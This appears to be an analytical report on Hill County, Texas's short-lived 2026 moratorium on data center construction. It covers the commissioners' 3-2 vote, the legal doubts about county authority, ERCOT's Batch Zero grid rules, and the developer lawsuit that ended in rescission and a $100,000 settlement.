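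The attorney general normally has 180 days to answer a request. The Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests* (2026), published on 29 May, listed no relevant new opinions, so Hill County's commissioners apparently voted without an answer. It is unclear whether Paxton has answered either request since then. In August, while running for the US Senate, he released a plan to protect the power grid and communities from the effects of data centers (Medeiros, *Ken Paxton Unveils ‘Texas First’ Data Center Plan to Protect Grid, Communities*, 2026). The plan was a campaign proposal and did not change counties' legal powers.

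State officials have been able to go further than counties. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott directed the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to stop approving data centers until they had audited every one seeking a grid connection, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). The directive paused grid approvals rather than construction and gave counties no new powers.

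No Texas court appears to have decided whether a county can impose a construction moratorium. Hill County's order might have become the test case that Paterson said was missing, but the county rescinded it before a judge could rule. Another county that copied the order would probably lose in court, unless it had a special law like Hood County's or could tie a much narrower pause to a power it already had. Hays Free Press' *Rural counties face hurdles in regulating data centers* (2026) reported in July that rural counties trying to slow or block data centers were finding their legal authority limited. State lawmakers could give counties the power to pause construction, and their next regular session begins on 12 January 2027.

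## The arguments on each side of the 3-2 vote

None of the five members spoke in favor of data centers in any published account of the meeting, so the 3-2 vote for the moratorium may not have been a split between opponents and supporters of data centers.

### The meeting of 12 May

The moratorium was item 7 on the agenda, under a title that referred to "data processing construction activities" rather than data centers. Residents still filled the courtroom and the hallway outside, and their comments lasted nearly four hours, The Lakelander reported. Others could watch online.

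One man who lived 1,100 feet from a proposed site near Blum feared losing his view of the stars, according to Lee. Another speaker predicted that data centers would be obsolete in ten years and asked what would happen then, FOX 4 reported. Servers usually become outdated sooner than that, but an operator can replace them and keep the building. The bigger risk is that the owner goes bankrupt or loses its tenants. Commissioner Jim Holcomb had raised a similar problem in April, when he asked for decommissioning terms in any future tax abatement guidelines.

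The attendees' view was common, although people who attend county meetings are not a random sample. Lee reported that in a March Gallup poll, 71% of respondents said they would not want to live near a data center.

Holcomb said that many developers called the night before the meeting, as late as 10 p.m., to ask for a no vote, according to The Texas Tribune. In the courtroom, their representatives promised to be good neighbors and bring in tax revenue with few drawbacks. Pervez Siddique of Prime Power warned that a moratorium would be "a real hit" to the county's economy and tax base.

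Siddique also compared the noise of one planned data center to a home refrigerator, which is around 40 decibels. That could be true from far enough away, but Lee's account gives no distance. If the equipment produced 75 decibels at 100 feet, the noise would be about 54 decibels at the house of the man near Blum, which most people would hear as more than twice as loud as a refrigerator.

Siddique spoke in favor of data centers at the meeting, so FOX 4's report that nobody did was probably true only of residents. None of the press accounts mentions the four landowners who had agreed to sell to RCM Hill and had a lot of money at stake.

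### The county attorney's advice

When Commissioner Scotty Hawkins questioned whether the moratorium was legal, County Attorney David Holmes said he did not believe it was. Holmes had already told County Judge Shane Brassell the same thing. He cited the attorney general's opinion on solar farms, which he called "very analogous", and State Senator Paul Bettencourt's letter about Hood County. He pointed out that even cities could impose only two three-month moratoriums. He expected lawsuits from several developers, and perhaps from the attorney general's office, if the commissioners adopted the county's moratorium.

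According to RCM Hill, whose complaint relies on a recording of the meeting, one member then asked whether different wording would make the order legal. "You can revise it however you want," Holmes replied, before repeating that the county lacked the authority. RCM Hill acknowledged that a couple of words in the reply were hard to make out, but The Lakelander independently reported the same advice, so the substance is not in much doubt.

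At the April meeting, Holmes praised all five members for listening to residents and "actually taking some action", The Lakelander reported. On 12 May he told the commissioners they were "damned if you do and damned if you don't". His advice did not bind them, but anyone who voted yes would struggle to claim later that the legal problem had surprised them.

### How the members explained their votes

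| Member | Vote | Reason on record | Stated view of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Holcomb | For | Public health and safety, and time for studies | They were arriving too fast for the county to keep up |
| Larry Crumpton | For | None from the meeting | In April, doubted they would raise the county's revenue |
| Shane Brassell | For, breaking the tie | Time for studies, and pressure on the state to regulate | Did not want them in Hill County |
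| Scotty Hawkins | Against | The order was illegal | Wanted to stop them |
| Martin Lake | Against | None from the meeting | In April, complained about road damage and a state tax break |

Holcomb told the meeting that developers had found a "sweet spot" in a state with few rules and that the county needed to "tap the brakes". He described the moratorium as a matter of public health and safety that the county had to address. The Texas Tribune reported that a Hood County commissioner made much the same argument during that county's debate in February.

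Brassell said it had been hard to weigh private property rights against the county's future. He denied a rumor that he had been trying to attract the industry. "I do not want data centers in Hill County," he said, and said he had told every developer who contacted him the same thing. He accepted that other rural counties with plenty of land and few people might welcome them, and wanted each county to be able to choose.

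Hawkins agreed with Brassell about data centers but not about the moratorium. In RCM Hill's account of the recording, Hawkins said he was not against a moratorium but wanted to do it "the right way". Holcomb replied that "there's no right way to do it", because it was against the law, and Hawkins said, "exactly." The company chose these lines to make the majority look reckless, and a full transcript might give a different impression. If the quotations are accurate, Holcomb and Hawkins agreed that the county had no lawful way to impose a moratorium, but only Holcomb thought it should impose one anyway.

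Holcomb asked for a pause so that the county could do research, while Hawkins had the stronger stated goal of stopping data centers. This is the best evidence that the commissioners disagreed more about methods than about goals.

Crumpton's and Lake's reasons are less clear. Crumpton probably supported the moratorium's aim. Lakelander (2026) reported that when he voted to rescind it in June, he said "We tried" and blamed the county's liability. In April he had also accused the state of taking credit for lower taxes while leaving counties to find the money for roads. Lake may have shared Hawkins's legal objection, or he may have been more concerned about the cost of a lawsuit or the rights of landowners. Lake's complaints in April make it unlikely that he voted no because he favored data centers.

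### The case for a pause

Nobody at the meeting set out the case for the moratorium step by step, but Holcomb's and Brassell's remarks, there and in interviews afterwards, amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Data centers might do serious harm to the county, and nobody had studied the effects properly.
2. The county had no other way to halt construction while it studied them.
3. The county had already asked the state for help and had not received any.
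4. A moratorium would put pressure on state leaders to act.

There was enough evidence of possible harm, especially to small water systems and volunteer fire departments, to justify a study, but its usefulness would have been limited because the county could have acted on only some of the results. Officials could have used findings about roads, drainage and fire to write new standards, but they could not have refused a campus even if they had found that it would use too much groundwater. It is also unclear who would have done the study. Hood County's draft moratorium required the county to hire consultants, while press accounts of Hill County's order mention neither experts nor a budget.

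Brassell defended the vote two days later by saying, "I have no other mechanism but this," Lee reported. The county had no other way to halt construction, but it did have other ways to reduce the harm. At the same meeting, the commissioners supported hiring a county fire marshal to inspect new developments, an idea that predated the moratorium. They could also adopt a fire code, use their limited powers over heavy trucks, and refuse tax abatements. None of these would have kept out a developer who followed the rules and did not need a tax break. Hawkins wanted to stop data centers lawfully but is not on record as saying how.

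The county requested help in a resolution on 24 April, asking state lawmakers and agencies for stricter rules on data centers, more research into their effects on infrastructure, and more authority for counties. The commissioners adopted the moratorium 18 days later. The Legislature was not in session and could not have passed a law in that time unless Governor Greg Abbott had called a special session, so its inaction did not show that the request had failed.

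The better argument for the moratorium was that developers could start building before lawmakers met for their next regular session in January 2027. "If we don't do something to tap the brakes, it'll be too late," Holcomb said. But a twelve-month moratorium would have expired by 12 May 2027, and the regular session can run until 31 May. Most new Texas laws take effect about 90 days after a session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to bring them in sooner, so the county would probably have had to extend the moratorium.

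### Whether the vote put pressure on the state

Abbott's office declined to comment on the moratorium, according to Insurance Journal. Bettencourt told Lee that counties should wait for the Legislature, because otherwise Texas would have "254 mini-states on development", one for each county.

Bettencourt's argument is weaker than it sounds, because Texas cities already have different zoning rules and developers still build in them. Different rules in each county would be inconvenient, but Brassell reasonably argued that a county short of jobs and a county short of water might want different things. That is a good reason for lawmakers to give counties more power, but it does not show that Hill County already had that power.

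On 10 June, less than a month after the vote, Abbott changed his tone and recommended new laws to regulate the industry. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, called this "striking" for a Republican governor in a business-friendly state. By the end of the month, Abbott was calling for a ban on data center development in rural Texas. Goldenstein and Guo (2026), in *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas*, linked his earlier proposals to a backlash from rural communities.

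This is roughly what Brassell and Holcomb had hoped for, but it is impossible to say how much of it was due to them. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had already asked senators in March to study data centers' effects on water, electricity and landowners, and a Senate committee held a hearing in April on who should pay the electricity costs. Residents were also protesting in many other counties, and Abbott was running for reelection.

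The pressure had also not produced a law by late summer. After Abbott paused grid approvals in August, critics said he needed to call lawmakers back to Austin to pass one, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). Two weeks later, Hunt and McAfee (2026) reported in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* that efforts to regulate the industry had made little progress because state leaders were divided.

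The vote may have had more influence on other counties. Brassell told The Texas Tribune that he had spoken to many county judges who were waiting for someone else to go first. On 27 July the commissioners of Austin County, a rural county west of Houston, unanimously adopted a moratorium on AI data centers and battery storage. It was milder than Hill County's because it set up a vetting process instead of banning construction outright, according to The Sealy News' *Austin County Approves Moratorium on AI Data Centers, Battery Storage* (2026). Austin County acted almost eight weeks after Hill County had backed down, so the lawsuit had not deterred every county.

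### The case against the moratorium

The main objection was that the order was probably void. A developer willing to sue could probably get it overturned, so it gave residents little lasting protection. It could still delay a project by scaring away tenants and lenders, as RCM Hill said it had done to Aquila. But the county might then have to pay for the delay.

Hill County could not easily afford to lose a large case. Halfway through its 2026 budget year, it had collected about 80% of its budgeted revenue, according to Lakelander (2026). The general fund had taken in $18.7 million by then. If that was also about 80% of the fund's total for the year, the total would be about $23 million, and RCM Hill's $100 million claim would equal more than four years of that income.

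| Possible award | Per household (about 14,000) | Compared with a year's county tax on an average home ($882) |
|---|---|---|
| RCM Hill's spending so far, about $1 million | $71 | 8% |
| RCM Hill's full claim, $100 million | $7,143 | About 8 years' tax |

The full claim was a developer's opening demand, and a judge might have awarded far less or nothing. Insurance might also have covered some of the cost. But legal fees could have been substantial even if the county won, and companies other than RCM Hill could also have sued.

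Brassell expected a lawsuit ("We're gonna get sued," he told Lee) and hoped the Legislature would take over the problem in January. The county could limit its legal costs by dropping the moratorium as soon as somebody sued, but the moratorium would then be mostly symbolic. Defending it for a full year to allow time for studies could be ruinously expensive.

Siddique's warning about lost tax revenue was less persuasive, because a pause would mostly postpone the revenue unless developers went elsewhere. Aquila was the exception, because missing ERCOT's Batch Zero study could have delayed the project well beyond the year or ended it.

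Brassell said that he was threatened with lawsuits within 24 hours of the vote and that the threats made the developers' promises to be good neighbors harder to believe. This seems unfair to the developers, since a company can be a considerate neighbor and still object to an order that the county's own attorney thought was illegal. The stronger reason for doubt was that the county could not enforce those promises unless a developer signed an agreement.

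### Whether officials may break the law as a protest

Holcomb hoped that state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance. Brassell called it "a shot across the bow" and told the meeting that people in Austin were probably watching. On this view, the moratorium could be worth adopting even if a judge later struck it down, because it was partly meant to get attention.

RCM Hill argued that the three members who voted yes had violated their oaths of office, in which Texas officials swear to "preserve, protect, and defend the Constitution and laws" of the country and the state. The company quoted US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who warned in 1928, "If the Government becomes a lawbreaker, it breeds contempt for law."

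The seriousness of the charge depends on what the members believed. In RCM Hill's account of the recording, Brassell said "it's illegal" before he voted for the order. The company quoted only those two words, so he could have been giving his own opinion or repeating Holmes's. Holcomb's reported statement that "it's against the law" is harder to interpret as repetition, especially as he also reportedly said "we're out over our skis here". RCM Hill claimed that Crumpton admitted the same thing but did not quote him. Brassell told Lee in an interview that he was not trying to break the law. Robert Paterson's more favorable view of the county's legal position appeared in the press after the vote, and no account mentions a lawyer telling the commissioners beforehand that they might win.

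Supporters could compare the vote to civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls described as a public, nonviolent breach of the law meant to change the law, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Brassell and Holcomb acted in public and said what they wanted to change. But a protester who blocks a road risks his own arrest, while the commissioners mostly risked money belonging to taxpayers, RCM Hill and the four landowners. They also used government power to stop other people from doing something lawful, which needs more justification than refusing to obey an order.

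San Francisco's mayor tried a similar protest in 2004 by having officials issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, contrary to state law. The California Supreme Court ruled that local officials could not ignore a statute just because they thought it was unconstitutional, and it voided about 4,000 marriages. The dispute still led to lawsuits over the marriage law, and same-sex couples won in 2008. So official defiance can help change a law, even when a court rejects it and the people who relied on it are hurt. But San Francisco could argue that the marriage law was unconstitutional, while Hill County's complaint was that the Legislature had not given it enough power, a decision the Texas constitution largely leaves to the Legislature.

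The best defense of the vote is that Texas needed a test case. Texas courts do not give advisory opinions, so a county usually has to act before it can get a ruling. That is a poor reason for a twelve-month halt that at least one of its supporters apparently thought was illegal, though it would have been a good reason for a narrow order that the county was prepared to defend, such as a short pause on large buildings while it wrote a fire code. Hood and Delta counties had already asked the attorney general about moratoriums, and an answer was due by about September. Waiting for it would have meant some delay for Hill County but no damages.

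In Angelina County, in East Texas, County Judge Keith Wright followed state law. He shared residents' concerns about a data center in Lufkin but told them the county had no authority to impose a moratorium and that they should complain to state lawmakers. "They don't trust us," he said of the Legislature, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). His approach put no taxpayers at risk, but it did not slow data center development. Another data center in the county had already cleared major hurdles without input from local officials.

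The commissioners could have taken a middle course by approving the text of a moratorium as a declaration that they would adopt it if the Legislature ever gave counties the power. State leaders and developers would have understood the message, and RCM Hill would have had much less to sue over. The declaration probably would not have made national news.

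## Whether developers chose rural Texas to avoid regulation

Some national coverage presented the moratorium as a response to data center developers moving to the countryside to escape regulation. This coverage relied on a post on X by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers target rural territory to bypass city construction bans* reported the firm's argument that developers can build sooner outside city limits because land there needs no city council approval, rezoning vote or land-use review. The same website's *Texas county passes data center ban for rural areas for a year* applied the argument to Hill County, describing data centers as "moving to remote areas to skirt regulations".

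The website had little evidence from the county. It quoted Commissioner Jim Holcomb's remark about a "sweet spot" with "limited regulations, limited enforcement, limited code". Holcomb could have meant rural counties or Texas as a whole, and he did not say that any developer had told him why it came. The article also gave Provident's project, which it placed on unincorporated land, as the reason for the moratorium. That site was very probably inside Hillsboro, where the city controls zoning, so the article's main example was a developer that had chosen a city.

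The reporting combined three claims that need different evidence:

1. A growing share of data center projects is going to land outside cities.
2. Light regulation is one of the reasons.
3. Avoiding regulation is the main reason.

There is good evidence that data center projects are moving outside cities, partly because regulation is light there. Evidence that light regulation is the main reason is much more limited, especially in Hill County.

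### How many projects are outside cities

The Texas Tribune counted 335 existing data centers in Texas and at least 248 planned ones. Only 12% of the existing data centers (about 40) were on unincorporated land, compared with nearly half of the planned ones (about 120). If developers built every planned project, about 27% of all Texas data centers would be on unincorporated land, and most would still be in cities.

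According to Foxhall and colleagues, Tribune reporters made the count by combining lists from two companies that track the industry, Cleanview and Data Center Map, and removing duplicates by hand. They added projects from their own reporting and used each site's coordinates and census data to work out what kind of area it was in.

Small errors in the lists would not explain so large a shift, but the count has other weaknesses. Developers announce more projects than they build. City limits also move, so some existing data centers may have been outside a city when they opened, which would make the older pattern look more urban than it was. And the great majority of Texas land is outside cities, so a developer who picked a large tract at random would usually end up on unincorporated land.

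Pew, a nonprofit research organization, found a similar shift across the country, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

| | The Texas Tribune | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Texas | United States |
| Existing data centers | 12% on unincorporated land | 87% in urban areas |
| Planned data centers | Nearly half on unincorporated land | 67% in rural communities |
| Source of the data | Cleanview, Data Center Map and the Tribune's own reporting | Data Center Map |

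Both counts used Data Center Map, so they are not fully independent. They also measure different things, because "unincorporated" refers to who governs the land and "rural" to how many people live around it. A rural site can be inside a small city with zoning, as Provident's was, and a suburban site can be on land that no city governs. Pew's figures therefore show that developers are moving away from big cities, but they don't show that developers are choosing places with fewer rules.

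Most of the Texas projects are also not remote. Foxhall and colleagues found that the vast majority were in urban and suburban counties with more than 50,000 people. That threshold is fairly low, since Hood County, which the Tribune elsewhere calls rural, has 62,000. Hill County, with 36,000 people, falls below it but is hardly isolated. Interstate 35 runs through Hillsboro, and data centers have long clustered near the highway between Dallas-Fort Worth and San Antonio. A developer could have chosen Hill County for much the same reasons that earlier developers chose other sites along the highway.

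### Land and power

Foxhall and colleagues found that, among data centers with published figures, the average planned facility would need five times the power capacity of the average existing one. Fewer than half of the planned projects had a published figure, so the true ratio could be quite different. Larger campuses need more land, and few cities have 800 empty acres in one place, let alone the 2,000 that Nexus bought.

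Ning Lin, the chief economist at the University of Texas at Austin's Center for Energy Economics, told the Star-Telegram that developers used to look for places with good connections to the grid and to fiber-optic cables, but now go to resources such as natural gas and build the infrastructure themselves. Nexus fits this description, because it planned to run its campus on its own gas plant.

Access to electricity can almost completely explain why developers chose some rural sites. In Somervell County, southwest of Fort Worth, Amazon planned a data center next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, on land owned by the power company Vistra. The county has about 10,000 people, so the project would count as rural by most definitions, but the nuclear plant was there long before Amazon looked for a site.

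Cheap land is a weaker explanation, at least for Project Aquila. RCM Hill agreed to pay about fourteen times the appraised value of most of the land, which a developer can afford because land is a tiny part of the cost. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rural Texas conservatives love free markets* reports that the developer Crusoe proposed a $34 billion, 800-acre data center in Leon County, southeast of Hill County. The $80 million that RCM Hill agreed to pay for its land would be about a quarter of 1% of that cost. It makes sense for a developer to overpay for a site that can open a year sooner, whether because a power line is nearby or because no city has to give permission.

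On 17 January 2025, RCM Hill sent a questionnaire about the project's electricity needs to Lone Star Transmission, which owns a high-voltage line through the county. In April it paid $183,000 in advance for a study of the grid connection. It signed its first land contract no earlier than that month. This timing suggests that access to power helped determine the site, although RCM Hill may already have known that the county had no zoning.

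The national figures are the best reason to doubt that developers are moving to rural areas mainly to avoid regulation. In many states, counties can zone land and refuse projects. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centers, much of it outside the county's towns, where the county controls zoning. Tom's Hardware acknowledged that developers who avoid cities usually still need approval from county officials and planning boards. If developers are moving to rural land even where a county can turn them down, the need for land and power probably explains much of the shift.

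### Light rules as an attraction

Texas is different because most of its counties cannot refuse a data center, and the industry openly says that the state's rules are part of its appeal. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Foxhall and colleagues that Texas attracted projects with its business-friendly regulation, along with its workforce, land, water and fiber. Cully Cavness, a co-founder of Crusoe, said in March 2026 that building in Texas was "relatively smoother" than in many other states. These statements help explain why developers chose Texas over another state, but not why they would choose a county over a city, because a site in Dallas is under the same state government.

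Lin said companies may also be drawn to rural areas because unincorporated land has fewer regulatory hurdles, which lets data centers open faster. Experts told the Tribune much the same. Robert Paterson, the land-use specialist who thought Hill County might have a legal case, said the state had always treated counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers".

Developers who choose a site inside a city risk having the city reject their project. In February 2026 hundreds of people protested outside the San Marcos city hall while residents spent eight hours urging the council to reject a data center. The council voted down the zoning change the project needed. RCM Hill had already signed all four of its land contracts, so that vote can't have led the company to avoid cities, but developers had good reason to expect votes like it. *Data center development* (2026), an article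 by the law firm DLA Piper, reported that developers and investors were looking at zoning and the risk of lawsuits earlier in a project. The firm sells advice on those subjects, but its account fits what happened in San Marcos.

In July, Leon County's commissioners turned down Crusoe's application for tax breaks because it was incomplete, but they said they could not block the data center itself. Residents told the Inquirer they thought that lack of authority was why companies were targeting rural areas. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, said developers love farmland because it is flat and clear, has water and electricity, and "they can just come in and start building".

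The best evidence of developers' motives in Hill County comes from one of them, RCM Hill. Before the moratorium, the company asked the county whether Project Aquila needed county approval. County Judge Shane Brassell replied with a signed letter confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. RCM Hill told the court that this confirmation was "critical" to its decision that the site was suitable.

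RCM Hill's business model makes it plausible that the company chose rural Texas to avoid regulation. It is a real estate developer that prepares sites for data centers, not one of the hyperscalers (the biggest technology companies) that Tom's Hardware described as looking for land. Its complaint describes interest from possible tenants and other developers. It could offer them mainly land that had a good chance of getting power and where no local official could reject the project. A site that still needed a rezoning vote would have been worth less.

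But the letter does not prove that RCM Hill came to Hill County to avoid regulation. Any careful buyer of industrial land checks the zoning, and a factory developer might have asked for the same letter. RCM Hill gives no date for the letter, so it could have requested it after choosing the site for other reasons. Because the company was suing over the county's new rule, it also had a reason to emphasize how much it had relied on the absence of one. The complaint is good evidence that not needing local approvals mattered to the company, but it does not show that this mattered more than power, since the project needed both.

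Diorio's position is harder to reconcile with the idea that the industry mainly wants to escape local government. He told the Star-Telegram that it made the most sense to "give more local control to communities" instead of setting one rule for all of Texas. His statement may have been partly public relations, and he did not say counties should be able to refuse projects. His group's members include Google and Amazon, which can afford long negotiations. A small developer trying to keep its place in line for a grid connection may have different priorities.

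### How Batch Zero treats local approvals

Brassell's letter was also useful for getting a place on the grid. Until 2026, transmission companies studied each large new user separately and sent the results to ERCOT. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explained that this method could not handle the surge in requests. Companies had to keep repeating studies, and the backlog grew. Under Batch Zero, ERCOT instead studies many projects together. The Public Utility Commission approved the rules on 18 June.

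ERCOT divides projects into three groups:

- **Base load** covers projects that are already running or are far enough along to keep their capacity without another study.
- **Studied load** covers projects that ERCOT will study before offering them an amount of power for each of six years. Their developers then have 30 days to sign a connection agreement.
- **Everything else** has to wait for a later batch.

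Base load is the best category for a project because ERCOT counts it as existing demand when calculating how much power is left for other projects. ERCOT created several ways to qualify, two of which were open to projects that had finished their grid studies but were not yet running. Only one of those two required local approvals (ERCOT, 2026). The table compares them with the requirements for studied load.

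| | Base load, with a customer | Base load, with local approvals | Studied load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local approvals | Report plans and progress | Hold every discretionary approval, or attest that the project needs none | Report plans and progress |
| Customer | A binding contract, unless the developer will use the power itself | Not required | Not required |
| Construction | Order the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and authorize work on the connection | Sign contracts to build the data center and its substation | Not required |
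| Deposit for grid upgrades | Depends on the upgrades | Depends on the upgrades | $50,000 per megawatt |

The requirement for local approvals favors places where nobody can refuse a project. Suppose two developers have finished their grid studies and hired builders, but neither has a customer. One needs a city to rezone its site, while the other's site is in a county with no zoning. The city developer has to win the rezoning vote before ERCOT's July deadline, but the county developer can attest that it needs no approval and attach a letter like Brassell's. If the city council delays its vote until August, the city project drops into the studied group, where it may get less power or wait longer for it.

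ERCOT had a sensible reason for the requirement. A project that a council might still reject could tie up capacity that another project was ready to use. But the rule treats a place that has no power to reject a data center the same as a place that has approved one.

RCM Hill seems to have overstated how the rule applied to Project Aquila. It told the court that it had to make the attestation to stay in Batch Zero, and that the moratorium's waiver clause made this impossible. But it also said that Aquila had qualified as studied load, and under the final rules a developer in that group only has to report its plans, timetable and progress on approvals. RCM Hill would have had to disclose the moratorium, but the project would not have been disqualified automatically. The company relied on a draft from May and sued three weeks before regulators approved the final version, so it may not have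 known this.

Aquila could still have lost its place if the moratorium frightened investors. RCM Hill needed to deposit $61.75 million by 24 July, at $50,000 per megawatt. That was more than sixty times what it had spent on the project so far.

The approvals rule also came too late to explain why RCM Hill chose Hill County. RCM Hill signed its last land contract in January 2026, and companies were still sending ERCOT their first comments on the Batch Zero proposal in March. The rule could give future developers another reason to look outside cities if ERCOT keeps it for later batches.

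That advantage may be smaller now that the state is examining projects more closely. When Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in August, he warned that the state could deny grid access to developers that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). By mid-September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Developers cannot avoid these questions by moving from a city to a county, though they might avoid some of them by staying off the grid and generating their own power.

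### Developers who accepted local oversight

Data center proposals in Hood County suggest that developers did not choose rural Texas mainly to avoid local rules. A special watershed law lets Hood County require development permits and review plans, which Hill County could not do. Developers still proposed eight data centers in Hood County, covering more than 7,600 acres. Four of the proposals arrived between February and April 2026, while the county's commissioners were debating a moratorium and tightening their rules.

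Some of those developers may have hurried to apply before the rules became stricter, and others may have expected the county to be lenient because it had already approved noisy cryptocurrency mines. But Hood County also had good access to power. Projects Red and Yellow, for example, were next to two existing power plants. The Tribune listed cheap land, available power, fiber and a lack of local restrictions on business among the county's attractions.

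Granbury, the county seat, annexed the site of one of the eight projects, which gave the city zoning power over the land. Since 2019, Texas cities have generally needed the consent of landowners or voters to annex land, so the owner probably agreed. In April 2026, Granbury's council also rezoned about 2,000 acres for a power plant to serve a data center. A developer can have good reasons to accept a city's rules, especially if it wants city water or other services.

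Provident's project is the clearest counterexample in Hill County. The company chose land that belonged to Hillsboro's economic development corporation, then spent much of the next two years negotiating with the city, largely over water. It could have looked for farmland a few miles away and avoided most of these talks, though it would still have needed water.

Provident was willing to negotiate with local officials, but it had chosen land already zoned for heavy industry, one of the few kinds of city site where a data center did not need the council's approval. The city's influence came mostly from its water and its ties to the corporation that owned the land.

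## The lawsuit, the rescission and what residents obtained

RCM Hill could not wait a year for Hill County to finish its studies. The company believed it had to confirm by 10 July that Project Aquila had every local approval it needed to keep its place in Batch Zero. Its $61.75 million grid deposit was due by 24 July, and ERCOT would classify projects on 7 August. RCM Hill told the court that missing these dates would delay Aquila by a year or more. It also said talks with possible tenants, investors and lenders had stopped once the moratorium made national news.

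The day after the vote, RCM Hill gave the county a week to rescind the order, but the commissioners did not act by the deadline. They planned a closed session on possible litigation for 26 May but cancelled it after residents complained that the agenda described it in too little detail to comply with the Texas Open Meetings Act, Lakelander reported. Another resident asked the commissioners to refuse every waiver request until they had finished their studies. RCM Hill sued the next day. The closed session probably would not have prevented the lawsuit, but the commissioners lost a chance to plan their response in private.

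### The constitutional claims

RCM Hill mainly argued that the county had no power to adopt the order. The company also claimed that the order violated its constitutional rights, and those were the claims that could lead to a large award of damages.

The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes. Courts also apply this to regulations that have much the same effect as a seizure. RCM Hill argued that only a data center could justify paying $100,000 an acre, so the moratorium threatened to destroy the site's entire value to the company.

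This was a difficult claim to win. The US Supreme Court automatically requires compensation when a regulation permanently removes all economic value from land, but the order was temporary and the site was still worth about $7,100 an acre as farmland. A court would more likely have weighed the company's loss, its reasonable expectations and the nature of the county's action. County Judge Shane Brassell's letter about permits would have helped RCM Hill show that it reasonably expected no local obstacle. The company's loss would have depended mostly on whether Aquila lost its place in Batch Zero because of the delay.

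The taking claim also did not fit well with the company's main argument, that the order was void. In a 2005 case, the Supreme Court said that the Fifth Amendment requires payment for otherwise proper government action, and that paying compensation cannot make an improper action lawful. If the order was void, the natural remedy was to strike it down. Companies often make both arguments in case one fails, but RCM Hill was less likely to win $100 million with its stronger argument.

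The due process claim rested on the rule that a government may not take away property arbitrarily or without fair procedures. RCM Hill objected that the waiver clause had no clear standards and that the order burdened only new data centers. The second objection was weaker because the order also covered power plants and battery storage.

RCM Hill also said the order interfered with its contracts. The US and Texas constitutions both limit laws that impair contracts, but the moratorium did not change what the company and the four landowners had promised each other. It threatened to make the deal unprofitable, which is usually a weaker basis for a claim.

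RCM Hill had not asked for a waiver, so the county could have replied that the lawsuit was premature. The company argued that it did not need to ask because the order was void and the waiver clause was defective.

Brassell and commissioners Jim Holcomb and Larry Crumpton probably faced little risk of paying damages themselves. RCM Hill sued them in their official capacities, which generally makes the county responsible, and acknowledged that legislative immunity might protect their votes.

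### The $100 million figure and the county's budget

Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026) reported that RCM Hill wanted a ruling that the county had exceeded its authority, and that the company said the moratorium could expose the county to more than $100 million in liability. Headlines described the case less precisely as a $100 million lawsuit.

The county's proposed 2026 budget had revenue of $34.6 million, spending of $34.4 million and a general fund balance of about $9.5 million, according to Lakelander's *Proposed Hill County budget tax rate filed* (2025). The full claim was therefore almost three times that revenue and more than ten times the fund balance.

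Only about 1% of the $100 million was money RCM Hill had already spent. Most of the rest would have had to be the company's obligations to the landowners or profit it might have made on the site. Courts are reluctant to award profits that depend on uncertain future events, and Aquila still needed tenants, financing and power. But even a tenth of the claim would have used up the county's general fund balance, so the commissioners had reason to take the threat seriously.

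### The rescission and the settlement

Residents again urged the commissioners to keep the moratorium when they met on 4 June. After a long public comment session, the court went into closed session with its lawyers, then voted unanimously to rescind it. Holcomb said the county faced significant liability and that, with the new development rules on the same agenda, "some of our goals — not all of our goals — have been achieved," The Lakelander reported. Crumpton also gave liability as his reason.

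Crumpton said he respected how Scotty Hawkins and Martin Lake voted in May because they were trying to protect the county, according to Lakelander's *Pct 3 commissioners resignation accepted* (2026). This is secondhand evidence, but it suggests that Lake's no vote, like Hawkins's, had more to do with legal risk than with support for data centers.

Rescinding the order did not end the lawsuit. On 9 June, County Attorney David Holmes said officials had hoped for a quick dismissal, but RCM Hill had given no sign that it would drop the case (Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026)). Repealing a rule usually ends a dispute over its future effect, but a company can still seek damages for harm it has already suffered.

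The two sides had settled by mid-July. RCM Hill withdrew the lawsuit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. Brassell said the money would come from a contingency fund and would not reduce county services.

The payment was one-thousandth of the amount in the headlines, or about $7 for each household in the county. The deal also made sense for RCM Hill, because the company no longer had to explain the moratorium to ERCOT and any remaining claim would have been for harm from an order that lasted 23 days. Continuing to fight over fees and damages could easily have cost the county more than $100,000.

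Brassell told KXXV that the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways" but had helped the county discover projects it did not know about. This is plausible, because several developers contacted the county only after the moratorium appeared on the agenda. He told the Texas Tribune that some less desirable developers had left the county and that the pause had given officials time to write a checklist. He called the moratorium a success. He did not name the developers who left, so it is hard to tell whether they had serious plans.

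The moratorium may have had a longer effect on investors. RCM Hill said its funding sources were worried about operating in a county that might not follow its own laws. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a bulletin from the business law firm K&L Gates, called public opposition a major risk factor for data center development. If lenders agree, opposition could make rural projects more expensive even where a county cannot refuse them.

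Linda Pauley, who had spoken against data centers at earlier meetings, thought the county could have avoided the settlement by copying a moratorium on new green energy projects that Van Zandt County, east of Dallas, had passed in February. This is doubtful, because different wording would not have given Hill County a power it lacked, and Van Zandt's order did not cover data centers. Hill County's biggest problem was that its order stopped a company with a large project, a July deadline and the money to sue.

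### What the new checklist requires

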